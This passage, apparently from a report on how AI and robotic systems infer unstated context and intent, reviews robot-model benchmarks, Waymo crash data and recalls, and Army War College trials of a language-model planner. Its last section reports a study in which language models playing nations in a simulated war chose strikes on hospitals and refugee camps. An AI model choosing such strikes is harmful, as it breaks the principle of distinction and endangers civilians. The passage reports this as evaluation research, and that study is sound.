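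The car wash question and the paired scenarios in CORE-100 come closest to type 4, because the model has to work out what a goal requires. Oka's city guide test partly fits type 5, since the model has to revise its route when a path closes. The word game and the simulated house fit type 6, which includes giving each teammate the information they need. These matches are loose. The tests use everyday settings and provide little evidence about priorities in a military operation, and nothing in them resembles type 7, where a robot chooses its own tasks over a long period.

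Even people find type 5 difficult. Holder describes a field experiment by Shattuck (2000) in which battalion commanders wrote orders with a statement of intent, and their company commanders planned from those orders. Both then read a report of an unexpected change, such as an obstacle that made the company's mission impossible but left the larger purpose within reach. The battalion commanders judged that the company commanders' responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and six of those were poor matches, leaving 11 good ones (34 per cent). Some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant, and officers who had worked together for longer did not do significantly better.

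This is a sobering baseline for anyone who expects a machine to infer intent from an order. A good test would be to give a model the same orders and reports, mix its responses with those of company commanders, and have the battalion commander judge them without knowing which came from the model.

The judge should also record whether the model inferred the intent, guessed or asked, because a matching response could be a lucky guess, and a question might be the best response if the radio works. Holder allows the robot to ask at every level of the scale, but notes that the robot must first notice that something is unclear. Models don't do this reliably, as their results on PhysVista's questions about missing information showed.

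### Norms that differ by place

What people know often depends on local customs. SimpleToM assumes that shoppers can't examine food closely before they pay, which is true of a sealed can in an American supermarket. In a market where buyers open the sack and taste the grain, they would probably find any mould. The people who validated the stories all worked from the United States, so the answer key reflects what is obvious there. A model could score 100 per cent and still misjudge what a buyer at a village market knows.

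Song and colleagues survey research on how models handle such differences. They report that models are poor at understanding real-world social norms and adapting to other cultures, and have a limited grasp of how people in different cultures express emotion. Models also perform inconsistently on moral questions when researchers reword them or ask them in another language. The change of language is especially informative because a model that gives a different verdict on the same situation in another language isn't applying a stable understanding of that situation. It might be adapting to the customs of the people who speak that language, but this would be a mistake if the question says where the events take place.

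The gap should be widest in places that people have written little about. Millions of English sentences presuppose how a supermarket works, but there may be almost no text about who gives way at a narrow bridge in a valley where few people write in their own language. Visitors' accounts supply some of this information, because outsiders write down customs that local people wouldn't think to mention. But these accounts have their own reporting bias, towards whatever surprised the visitor. Armed forces often operate in such places, so a model's average score across well-documented countries could be a poor guide to its performance there.

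Holder cites a 2002 study by Murphy for Australia's defence science organization, which found that American and Australian soldiers gave priority to different parts of a commander's intent, even though their armies are allies and share a language. A model that learned military habits mainly from American documents could misread an Australian order in ways that neither army would expect.

To test how a model would do in a particular valley, a researcher would need people from that valley to write the questions and agree on the answers. The questions should include pairs that differ only in place. For instance, both questions in a pair could say that every shop in a town has its shutters closed at noon on a Friday. This would be a reason to suspect shelling in one town, but in the other it would mean that the shopkeepers had gone to prayers.

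## Robots and vehicles in places unlike their training data

Civilian robots and driverless cars now work in places that were not in their training data, and people can count how often they fail. Robots trained in about a hundred homes can tidy a kitchen they have never been in. Waymo's driverless taxis have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in every city with enough data for a comparison. Both robots and driverless cars are less reliable when they face an unfamiliar event or combination of circumstances than when only the building or street is new.

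### New places, new tasks and new events

Distribution shift between training and use matters because a model's overall error rate depends on how often each situation comes up:

overall error = Σ (share of each situation × error rate in that situation)

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle makes a steering mistake on 1 per cent of dry stretches of road and 40 per cent of muddy ones. If 2 per cent of the stretches in its training and test data are muddy, its overall error rate on the test is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 40, or about 1.8 per cent. In a valley where half the stretches are muddy, the same model's error rate is 20.5 per cent. Its developers could easily miss the problem, because halving the errors on mud would improve their test result by only 0.4 percentage points. They also have no error rate for situations that never occur in the test data.

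A place can be new while the task stays the same, as when a vehicle delivers water along a road it has never driven. A task can be new in a familiar place, such as towing a broken-down lorry along the vehicle's usual road. An event can be new even when both the place and the task are familiar, such as a dam bursting above that road. Success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success with the others.

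### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A vision-language-action model takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Examples include Google's Gemini Robotics models and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training and its tests in homes that were not in its training data.

The training data included about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web. Given a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the cup", and then computes the movements:

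π(a, s | o, c) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, c)

Here o is the data from the cameras and joint sensors, c is the command, s is the subtask and a is the movements. The command affects the movements only through the subtask. If someone asks the robot to clear up quietly because a baby is asleep, the movements can reflect this only if the subtask mentions it or the cameras show the baby.

In three real homes, the robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. Black and colleagues report consistent success on these jobs, which mostly took two to five minutes. They scored partial progress, giving about 50 per cent for putting half the dishes in the sink, so a high average doesn't mean that the robot usually finished. Physical Intelligence itself describes the model as "far from perfect" and says it does not always succeed on the first try.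 The company wanted the robots to use familiar skills in new settings, not to learn new ones.

The best evidence of transfer comes from a comparison in mock homes. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations but kept the number of different examples the same, so any improvement came from the variety of locations rather than the amount of data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations had no data from the test homes, yet it did about as well as a control version that did.

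Without the data from other sources, even a model trained in the test homes did significantly worse. Leaving out only the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but it made the robot much worse at fetching kinds of objects that were not in its robot data. Black and colleagues suggest that the web data had given the model broad knowledge of objects. This is good evidence for the absorption view, because the model used general knowledge from pictures and text to control an arm. However, the tests were small, and the company ran them on its own model.

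Its successor is supposed to handle new tasks too. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports "the first signs" that a model can recombine skills it learned separately, for example to use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a two-armed industrial robot running π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80 per cent success rate, although the company had no folding data for that robot. The company says experienced operators did about as well the first time they tried the task with the same robot by remote control.

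A robot's results can depend heavily on how its task is worded. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can* quotes one of the researchers on an early experiment with an air fryer, in which the robot succeeded 5 per cent of the time. After the team spent about half an hour refining its explanation of the task, the robot succeeded 95 per cent of the time. If that is accurate, the model already had the necessary skills but did not use them under the first wording. This fits the intermediate view. The improvement is only limited evidence that the model had commonsense context, however, because the researchers had probably written some of the missing context into the instructions.

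### Small changes to familiar tasks

Other researchers test how much a robot model depends on details of its training scenes. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Current models score so high on these tasks that, according to *See What Matters* (2026), the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90 per cent "largely reflect rote memorization". If a bowl is always in the same spot, a model can succeed by sending the arm there without identifying the bowl or using the instruction.

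*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot models outside their training conditions by changing familiar tasks in controlled ways. *LoopVLA* (2026) lists seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise. In one failure, the reworded instruction called the target a dark-coloured dish, and the model picked out the cookies.

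Some changes lower a robot's success rate much more than others. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) proposes a method that succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time under new lighting and 93.3 per cent with new backgrounds, but 69.7 per cent with a moved camera and 66.0 per cent with a different starting position. It still beat the other methods tested on the last two changes. The paper gives a geometric explanation, which is that the same intention requires different movement commands when the camera or the arm starts somewhere else. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) presents another method, which greatly reduced failures caused by changes in appearance but still had trouble with reworded instructions and new starting positions.

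*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each change at three levels of severity. The table gives some of the percentage scores for a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the reported gripper position | 59.5 | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| Moved camera | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Shaking camera | 66.0 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61.0 | 56.0 | 42.5 |
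| Changed brightness | 62.0 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
| Reworded instruction | 61.5 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Extra objects | 72.0 | 78.5 | 81.5 |

The scores come in steps of half a point, which would fit 200 trials per level, so differences of a few points may be chance. The steady score on reworded instructions could mean the model understands different wordings, or that it relies mainly on the scene and makes little use of the words. The drop caused by typing errors suggests the words matter at least somewhat. A better test would keep the scene the same and ask for a different object. The rising scores for extra objects show a higher level isn't always harder for the model.

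A model that fails because someone has moved the camera may still have learned what a bowl is for, and its failure is not one of the kind of common sense a sergeant relies on. But a corporal who moves to a different seat in the cab can still drive, and a model that can't make such an adjustment will often fail before its background knowledge matters.

These results seem to contradict those for π0.5, which was trained on very different data. Researchers usually train a model on the original LIBERO tasks and then test it on the altered ones, so it may have seen few camera positions. Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on data from a hundred homes and several kinds of robot. In their own comparison, more locations helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, which suggests that variety explains part of the difference in results.

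### Predicting routes without a reliable map

A model can also predict familiar cases almost perfectly without learning the structure behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, each model had to write the turns between them.

The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn picked at random. Someone with a map would replan from the new position. The table shows the percentage of trips for which two of the models still produced a valid route to the destination. One model was trained on shortest paths and the other on random walks through the city.

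| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A small chance of a detour at each turn adds up over a journey. If the chance were 1 per cent per turn and a route had 40 turns, a length assumed here for illustration, about 67 per cent of journeys would have no detour (0.99⁴⁰). A success rate of 69 per cent would then mean that the first model failed on nearly every journey with a detour.

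The shortest-path model was trained only on efficient routes, so after a forced wrong turn it had to continue a sequence unlike those in its training data. The random-walk model's training data included inefficient routes, and it did far better after wrong turns. Its success rate still fell to 51 per cent when, at three quarters of the steps, the researchers forced the turn the model had given the lowest probability. As with π0.5, the more varied training data produced the more robust model.

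Checking only the next turn misses such weaknesses, because several turns are legal at most corners and a model can learn which ones are common. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a stricter measure from Vafa and colleagues. It compares two journeys that end at different corners, using continuations that are legal after only one of them. The model passes if it gives such a continuation a probability above 0.01 after the journey that allows it and below 0.01 after the other. A model that correctly tracked where each journey ended would pass easily.

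Later work suggests that some of these models learn part of the street map but lose track of their position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) tested a model on 10,000 journeys in which, three quarters of the time, the software forced the least likely legal move that still left the destination within reach. The model arrived on 63.6 per cent of them, made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7 per cent. Failures tended to occur when the model's internal signals for its current position were weak or noisy, and journeys recovered when the researchers corrected those signals. As with the car wash question, the model had learned something useful but could not use it reliably.

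A vehicle on a water run doesn't have to learn the roads from examples, because an engineer can give it a digital map, but nobody can give it an equally complete description of who gives way to whom or which limits a commander would waive.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A year later, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, and it predicted them accurately even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, but it was Isaac Newton who explained them with a force:

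F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and on the distance r between them (G is a constant). This law covers much more than orbits, including falling stones and tides.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether their model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation by training it a little further on a small set of examples in which the right answer was the force on a planet. A small set of examples fits many possible rules, so a model's answers in other cases show which rules it tends to apply. If the model had already represented Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to give correct forces elsewhere. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to work out which law the model's answers followed, and the result was nonsensical.

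Accurate predictions of orbits don't show that a model has learned the law, because a pattern that works only for orbits can predict them equally well. The objection that the model had no reason to learn about forces, since it could predict positions from the shape of the orbit, is largely the same point. The method tests only whether the model can put its knowledge to a new use after a little training, so the model might contain something equivalent to the law that this training failed to reach.

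The orbit model handled new places, in this case unfamiliar solar systems, but failed at a new task. Similarly, a vehicle that drives well in every town its developers try may have learned how traffic normally flows without learning why. The difference would show only when the vehicle had to use that knowledge for a different task, such as directing other vehicles round a blocked junction.

### Driverless cars in new cities

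Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the most evidence on context learned from sensor data. But its cars also use stored maps and rules that engineers designed, and can get advice from remote staff, so its record is evidence about the whole system rather than learning alone.

Waymo reports that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares their crash rate, regardless of fault, with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. The table shows crashes per million miles in which an injury was reported.

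| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Atlanta is the most recent city added to the analysis, first appearing in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In September 2025, Waymo had driven too few miles there for a comparison (Waymo, 2025). Its cars were in about 7 injury crashes in Atlanta, compared with about 56 expected at the human rate. They were in no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time, so the absence of such crashes is only weak evidence so far.

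These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check the crash counts against reports it must file by law, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the analysis with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

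The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they set a lower standard than a sober professional would. They cover surface streets but not freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo also decides where and when its cars operate. The results are good evidence that its system can move to another American city and remain much safer than the average driver, but they don't show how it would perform in an unmapped valley.

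### The San Francisco power cut

A crash rate is an average over ordinary miles, so failures in rare events hardly affect it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected 130,000 customers at its height put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

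Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. With so many lights out at once, these requests accumulated, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park.

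The designers had not allowed for the scale of the event. Asking for confirmation is sensible when one car meets one broken light, and it had worked in smaller outages. When hundreds of lights fail together, the requests can arrive faster than people can answer them. A human driver who sees three dark junctions in a row concludes that the power is off and stops treating each one as a separate problem. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. This supplied the missing context while the cars were in use, rather than through training.

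### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In late 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

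Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. Waiting for the bus and clearing the way are each reasonable rules, but the system gave priority to the wrong one. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had finished installing a correction by 17 November.

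Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents, some after the correction, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Both districts asked Waymo not to operate at school pick-up and drop-off times. Austin has the lowest injury-crash rate of the five cities in the table, so cars that rarely hit anyone can still break a rule that local parents take for granted.

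One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's error. According to a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car handled the uncertainty correctly by stopping and sending a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

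In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

### Floods, closed roads and a child behind a parked car

Two other recalls show that mistakes can have very different causes. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. This is very close to the hypothetical case of the water vehicle at the ford.

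The second recall, in June 2026, concerned freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 incidents in which cars entered closed sections, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles in both cities, so the cars met unfamiliar circumstances in a familiar place. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), the cars failed to recognize the signs marking the ramps as closed. This was a failure to see or interpret the signs, which weighing known facts more carefully would not have prevented.

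In both cases Waymo first limited where its cars could go. It kept them away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) notes that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a correction. A taxi company loses little by doing this, but a supply unit often can't avoid flooded areas, because the people who need its drinking water may be on the other side.

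A Waymo car's accident in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 raises the question of how early a driver should react to context. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school, and the Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Using a model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

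The comparison puts the human driver in "this same situation", so it assumes the driver would have been going as fast as the car was before she appeared. But many drivers would have slowed down before anyone ran out, because there were other children nearby, a crossing guard and a parked car blocking the view. The estimate leaves that out. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools at those times of day. To find out whether the system had taken the context into account, someone would have to compare its speed as it approached the school with the speed of careful drivers on the same street at the same hour.

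## Language models given military tasks

A language model can learn a good deal about military work from public text, because armies publish much of their doctrine and soldiers write memoirs and articles for professional journals. This text has its own reporting bias, since a memoir is more likely to describe an ambush than the uneventful deliveries before it. The text also omits much of what a sergeant takes for granted when giving an order. Staff colleges and researchers have tried language models on planning, interpreting a player's intentions and choosing targets, but nearly all the published trials took place in classrooms or simulations.

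### What public text leaves out

At least five kinds of military context are missing from public text. On the water run they might take these forms:

- classified material: a secret report says that the enemy has mined the verges of the north road
- unit habits: drivers in this company always approach a position from the rear
- a particular commander's preferences: the captain wants a radio call before any detour, however short
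- events after training: Second Platoon moved at noon
- deception: the enemy has noticed that the vehicles stop for ambulances, and has parked a stolen one across the road

An army could supply the first four in the model's current input or through further training if someone has recorded them in a usable form, but often nobody has. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, classified wargaming remains analog, and its data practices prevent anyone from training models on past games.

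No archive can contain the ambulance trick, because the enemy invents it after watching the vehicles. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer, and more data and processing power often help to find it. Mysteries involve intent, deception and shifting priorities. More data doesn't automatically solve them, and even someone who has found the solution may not know it. A camera and a good model can establish that the vehicle across the road is an ambulance, but whether it is bait is a mystery. A human driver can't be sure either, though one who has served in the area may know that the enemy has tried something similar before.

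### The Army War College trials

In late May 2025 the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, tried out a planning system called Donovan in a week-long war game at the secret level. Donovan is made by Scale AI and runs on large language models. Barry and Wilcox, in *Centaur in Training*, describe the game as the first classified one to focus on war plans for a theater army, the headquarters that directs Army operations across a region.

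Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report failures in three areas:

- Calculation: when a user asked for movement times, Donovan guessed from its data and did not compute them.
- Geospatial reasoning: it could not reason about distances and terrain, which made it even less reliable for movement tables, the schedules for moving units along their routes.
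- Long-term memory: it could not recall earlier rounds of work unless its users managed this for it.

Movement times show why a plausible guess isn't enough. If a column of vehicles has length L and travels at speed v to a place at distance d, the last vehicle arrives after

t = (d + L) / v

A column 3 kilometres long that travels 40 kilometres at 20 kilometres per hour needs 2 hours and 9 minutes for all of it to arrive. A model trained on many accounts of similar moves might give the plausible answer "about two hours". A plan based on that answer could leave the tail of the column on a bridge when the next convoy arrives.

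Poor arithmetic is different from a lack of commonsense context. A corporal would use a calculator and a map, and engineers can connect a model to both. But a corporal also knows to calculate a schedule for a shared bridge rather than estimate it, which Donovan apparently didn't do.

The memory failure has more to do with context, because much of what a staff takes for granted was decided earlier in the week. If the general ruled out the coast road on Monday and the system has lost that decision, it may propose the coast road again on Thursday. Like Second Platoon's move at noon, the decision was made after pretraining, so the system could not have learned it there. Wilcox and Pfaff add that Donovan did not improve afterwards, because the programme that paid for the licences had no way to fund further development.

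Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two further exercises at the War College. On 18 July 2025 a team on a course for theater army staff played a game about the Pacific using Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier trials, the organizers discouraged the team from using it at the start. The players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but did not account for limited resources. The players realized this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." By Wilcox and Metcalf's account, the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

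An experienced planner checks transport and ammunition without being told to, so the model seems to have lacked commonsense context or failed to use it. But Wilcox and Metcalf don't say whether the players had given Donovan the resource figures. If the players hadn't, a good staff officer would have asked for the figures, and the model's mistake was to produce a plan without requesting them.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan didn't suggest it. The lead facilitator said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

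Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that these models cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent. They attribute this to the models' design and say that nothing in the model would have suggested Taiwan. The claim about Taiwan is hard to believe, because public writing about China and the United States mentions Taiwan constantly, so GPT-4o and similar models must have learned the connection. Donovan probably had this knowledge but did not produce it without a cue. This fits the intermediate view and illustrates the frame problem as a question of relevance. The students missed Taiwan too, and their omission isn't taken to show that people can't reason abductively. Asking Donovan which other disputes the cyber-attack might affect would have tested whether it could make the link at all.

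Pfaff, who wrote about the May trial with Wilcox, has since taken almost the opposite view of abduction. He thinks AI is particularly valuable for generating and refining plausible explanations under uncertainty. In his hypothetical example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. The model then searches for radio signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation. The soldiers propose the explanations, while the model detects the anomaly and looks for evidence. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, because both would be compatible with a model that is poor at raising possibilities unprompted but good at following them up.

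Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they describe no team that played without Donovan for comparison. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better at noticing what a plan has left out, though nobody can tell from these exercises.

### What the models did well

The War College accounts contain little about Donovan's successes. Most of the favourable reports come from people who teach with language models, and these reports are more about speed and workload than judgement.

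*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a capstone exercise on large-scale combat at the Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers. The faculty used language models to play the headquarters above the students' own. This is a reasonable test of general military knowledge because a higher headquarters has to produce orders and answers that sound right to officers who know the format. It is more forgiving than a real operation because the instructors know the scenario and can correct a bad answer.

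A second article in Small Wars Journal (2026) covers a November 2025 wargame at the same college. It credits AI with helping students get through more work and helping novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. It also mentions Air Force exercises in which AI cut the time needed to judge the outcome of moves from hours to minutes. War Room, the War College's online journal, recommends using language models to reduce the faculty's work in running a game.

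Public text contains published doctrine, and a model that knows it helps novices most because they haven't learned it yet. An experienced staff needs help with things that aren't in the manual. This may explain part of the difference between the two colleges' reports, though the colleges also used the models for different jobs.

### Extracting intent from a player's words

A machine has to work out someone's intent before it can act on it. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with the board game Risk. Players saw where two opponents had placed their troops, placed 14 troops of their own, and described their strategy in a paragraph averaging about 100 words. They also rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, from −100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints, such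 as "I must have troops on Red". The task was to recover the ratings and constraints from the paragraph and the troop positions.

The researchers collected 1,053 examples from 230 people and used them to train a small language model with 125 million parameters. They tested it on 30 examples it hadn't seen. For comparison, they gave the same 30 examples to 114 people recruited online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

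| | Goals (of 6) | Constraints (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

A goal counted as correct if the answer fell in the right one of five bands, so random guessing would get about 1.2 of the six goals right. The trained model got fewer than half right, and the people who read the paragraphs did not do much better than chance.

The comparison with ChatGPT is out of date, but the reason the small model did better still matters. It was trained on about a thousand examples of how players in this game turn their thoughts into words and numbers, whereas ChatGPT and the human readers had only instructions and one worked example. As Tambwekar and colleagues point out, each player may have their own idea of what a rating of 60 means. The small model could learn the group's usual habits from its examples, but a model couldn't learn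 them from internet text because nobody had published them. The same would presumably apply to the habits of a supply company.

The study provides less evidence about implicit intent. The players filled in their goals and constraints before describing them, so each paragraph already contained much of what the model had to find. A harder test would remove the constraint that the player considered most obvious from each paragraph and ask readers and models to supply it. In the experiment, the model also did not play on from the goals it had extracted, so the study covers only the first half of turning intent into action.

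### A commander for simulated vehicles

*Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2025) describes a system that commands five uncrewed ground vehicles against five others in a simulated arena of 30 by 16 metres. One model describes the arena from an overhead view. A second model uses this description to give each vehicle a task, such as attack, retreat or lure, and a point to drive to.

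The system won 83 per cent of the time against opponents that followed fixed rules and 80 per cent against opponents trained by trial and error. The alternatives won only 56 to 72 per cent of the time.

Much of this skill came from 11 hand-written rules, which the researchers used to produce training examples. One rule was that a lone survivor facing several enemies should retreat. Without that training, the same pair of models won 67 and 71 per cent. People therefore wrote down much of the tactical knowledge, as the builders of expert systems did, and the models learned to apply it from pictures. Wang and colleagues think the system sometimes went beyond its rules. In one battle it sent two vehicles round separate sides of an obstacle to encircle two enemies, although a joint attack on one of them was the more obvious move.

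Two other figures make the results harder to transfer to real vehicles. The system took about 15 seconds per decision on average, and a vehicle at its top speed of 2 metres per second could cross the whole arena in that time. And according to the paper's own measures, only about two thirds of the vehicles' actions came from the decision model. (The survival rate of 0.90 divided by the "decision gain index" of 1.3 gives 0.69.)

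No human tells this commander anything, and its goal is always to eliminate the other team, so it never has to decide whether the sergeant would rather lose the vehicle or the water. The experiment tests whether the commander can plan tactics, not whether it can infer what a person intends.

### Directing drones by voice

The American armed forces want software that turns a commander's instructions, given by speech, text or touch, into actions by a fleet of uncrewed vehicles from different makers. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest in January 2026 to build this "orchestrator", with up to $100 million in awards. The contest runs in rounds of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one round can't enter the next. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that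 the contest lasts six months and that SpaceX and xAI are among the entrants.

Defense One (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the sponsors. (The software called Donovan is unrelated to this point.) He wants people to command machines "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". An order that states all of these leaves much less to commonsense context than the sergeant's one sentence about the water. But commanders under fire will leave things out, so Freestone's worry about losing intent when software converts loose words into exact commands applies here.

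Recognizing the words of a spoken order is probably easier than planning how to carry it out. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that one company, Primordial, says it has field-tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators. The article describes planning as a complex challenge of its own, because the software has to coordinate several kinds of vehicle, such as drones that fly cover for robot boats, and change the plan as new information arrives. The announcements date from the start of the contest, so they are evidence of what the armed forces want but not of what any entrant can do.

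The organizers could use the rounds to measure how well each fleet follows implicit intent. They could give each entrant some orders that omit a limit every officer would respect, such as keeping armed drones away from a hospital, and count how often the fleet respects it anyway. As in CORE-100, they should pair each such order with one where the limit doesn't apply.

### Choosing targets in simulated crises

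Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, came close to such a test. He had language models play six unnamed nations in an air conflict. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, and he used another prompt to summarize the results for the next turn. Half the actions were military strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Attacking purely civilian targets violates the principle of distinction in international humanitarian law, a rule few commanders would think to repeat in an order.

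Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a harm score, based on the average deaths in three past attacks on similar places. A bridge scores 5 and a hospital 210. The mean harm is the average score over all strikes on these targets, so strikes on nine bridges and one hospital give (9 × 5 + 210) / 10 = 25.5. He ran each of three models 30 times.

| | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Mean harm, turns 1–4 | Mean harm, turns 10–14 |
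|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

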